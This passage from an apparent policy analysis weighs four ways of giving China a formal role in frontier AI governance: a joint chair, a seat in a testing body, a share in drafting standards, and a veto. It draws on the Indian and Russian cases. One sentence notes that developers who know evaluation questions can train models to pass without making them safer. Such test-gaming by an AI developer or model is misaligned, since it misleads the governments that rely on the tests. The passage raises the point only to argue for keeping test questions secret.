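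The Indian case is also a reason to doubt that small benefits would be enough. India accepted inspections in return for both recognition and fuel, and the fuel solved a serious shortage. Exchanges about sandboxes would not solve China's chip shortage, but they might still be enough to secure incident alerts or common tests, which are much smaller concessions than a limit on development.

### Four designs for Chinese standing

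The United States and its partners could give China a formal role in several ways. The ratings below are inferences from the theories and historical cases, because nobody has tried most of these designs with frontier AI.

| Design | Influence for China | How easily others could withdraw it | Technical leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint chair of a dialogue or working group | Small to moderate: a say over the agenda | Very easily: the other chair can stop attending | Very low |
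| Seat in a body that develops model tests | Moderate: a say over how governments measure danger | Fairly easily, if the members agree | Low for general methods, high for test questions and results on unreleased models |
| Share in writing technical standards | Moderate, and large if companies worldwide adopt them | Easily for the seat, with difficulty for adopted standards | Low, since the final standards are available to everyone |
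| Veto over shared rules | Large | With difficulty, if a treaty grants it | None from the veto itself |

Joint chairing is the easiest step. The existing dialogue has two equal parties, and they could set up a working group with one Chinese and one American chair to define a reportable incident. China would then help write the rule it was expected to follow, which would make it easier to ask China for incident reports. But if the group never decided anything, Beijing might conclude that Washington had given it a title but no real say in decisions, much as the Group of Seven did with Russia.

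A seat in a testing body would mean more. The members of the safety institutes' network could admit China to discussions of general methods while withholding test questions and results for unreleased models. They would have good reason to withhold the questions, because a developer that knows them can train a model to pass without making it safer, and questions about biological weapons could themselves be dangerous. In return, the members could ask China to test its most capable models before release. They would still have to decide whether to trust Chinese institutions' reports on Chinese models.

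Helping to write AI standards would give China influence that is harder to take away. China already sits on the main international committee for AI standards, run jointly by ISO and IEC, so the new concession would be a role in writing standards for the most capable models. If companies in many countries built their products to a standard that Chinese experts had helped to draft, China would keep that influence even if Washington later walked out. Russia's seat lost its value because the other members could suspend it within days, and a role in writing standards partly solves that problem. An established power should therefore care more about what the standard contains than about who sits on the committee.

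A veto is the design that would bring China closest to equality, but its value depends on what China could block. Any state can already refuse to sign a treaty, so a veto over rules that apply to China would add almost nothing. A veto over rules for American companies would transfer real power, and Congress would be very unlikely to accept it. A veto over every change to shared safety rules could also stop the two governments from responding quickly to a new danger.

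The United States and China could avoid some of these problems with a narrower agreement in which a joint limit took effect only if both consented and lapsed if either withdrew. Of the four designs, this mutual veto gives China the best reason to consider a limit on development, because the limit would also bind the United States. The technical leakage would come from checking compliance, since inspectors could not confirm a limit on training without learning how many advanced chips each country had and what it was running on them.
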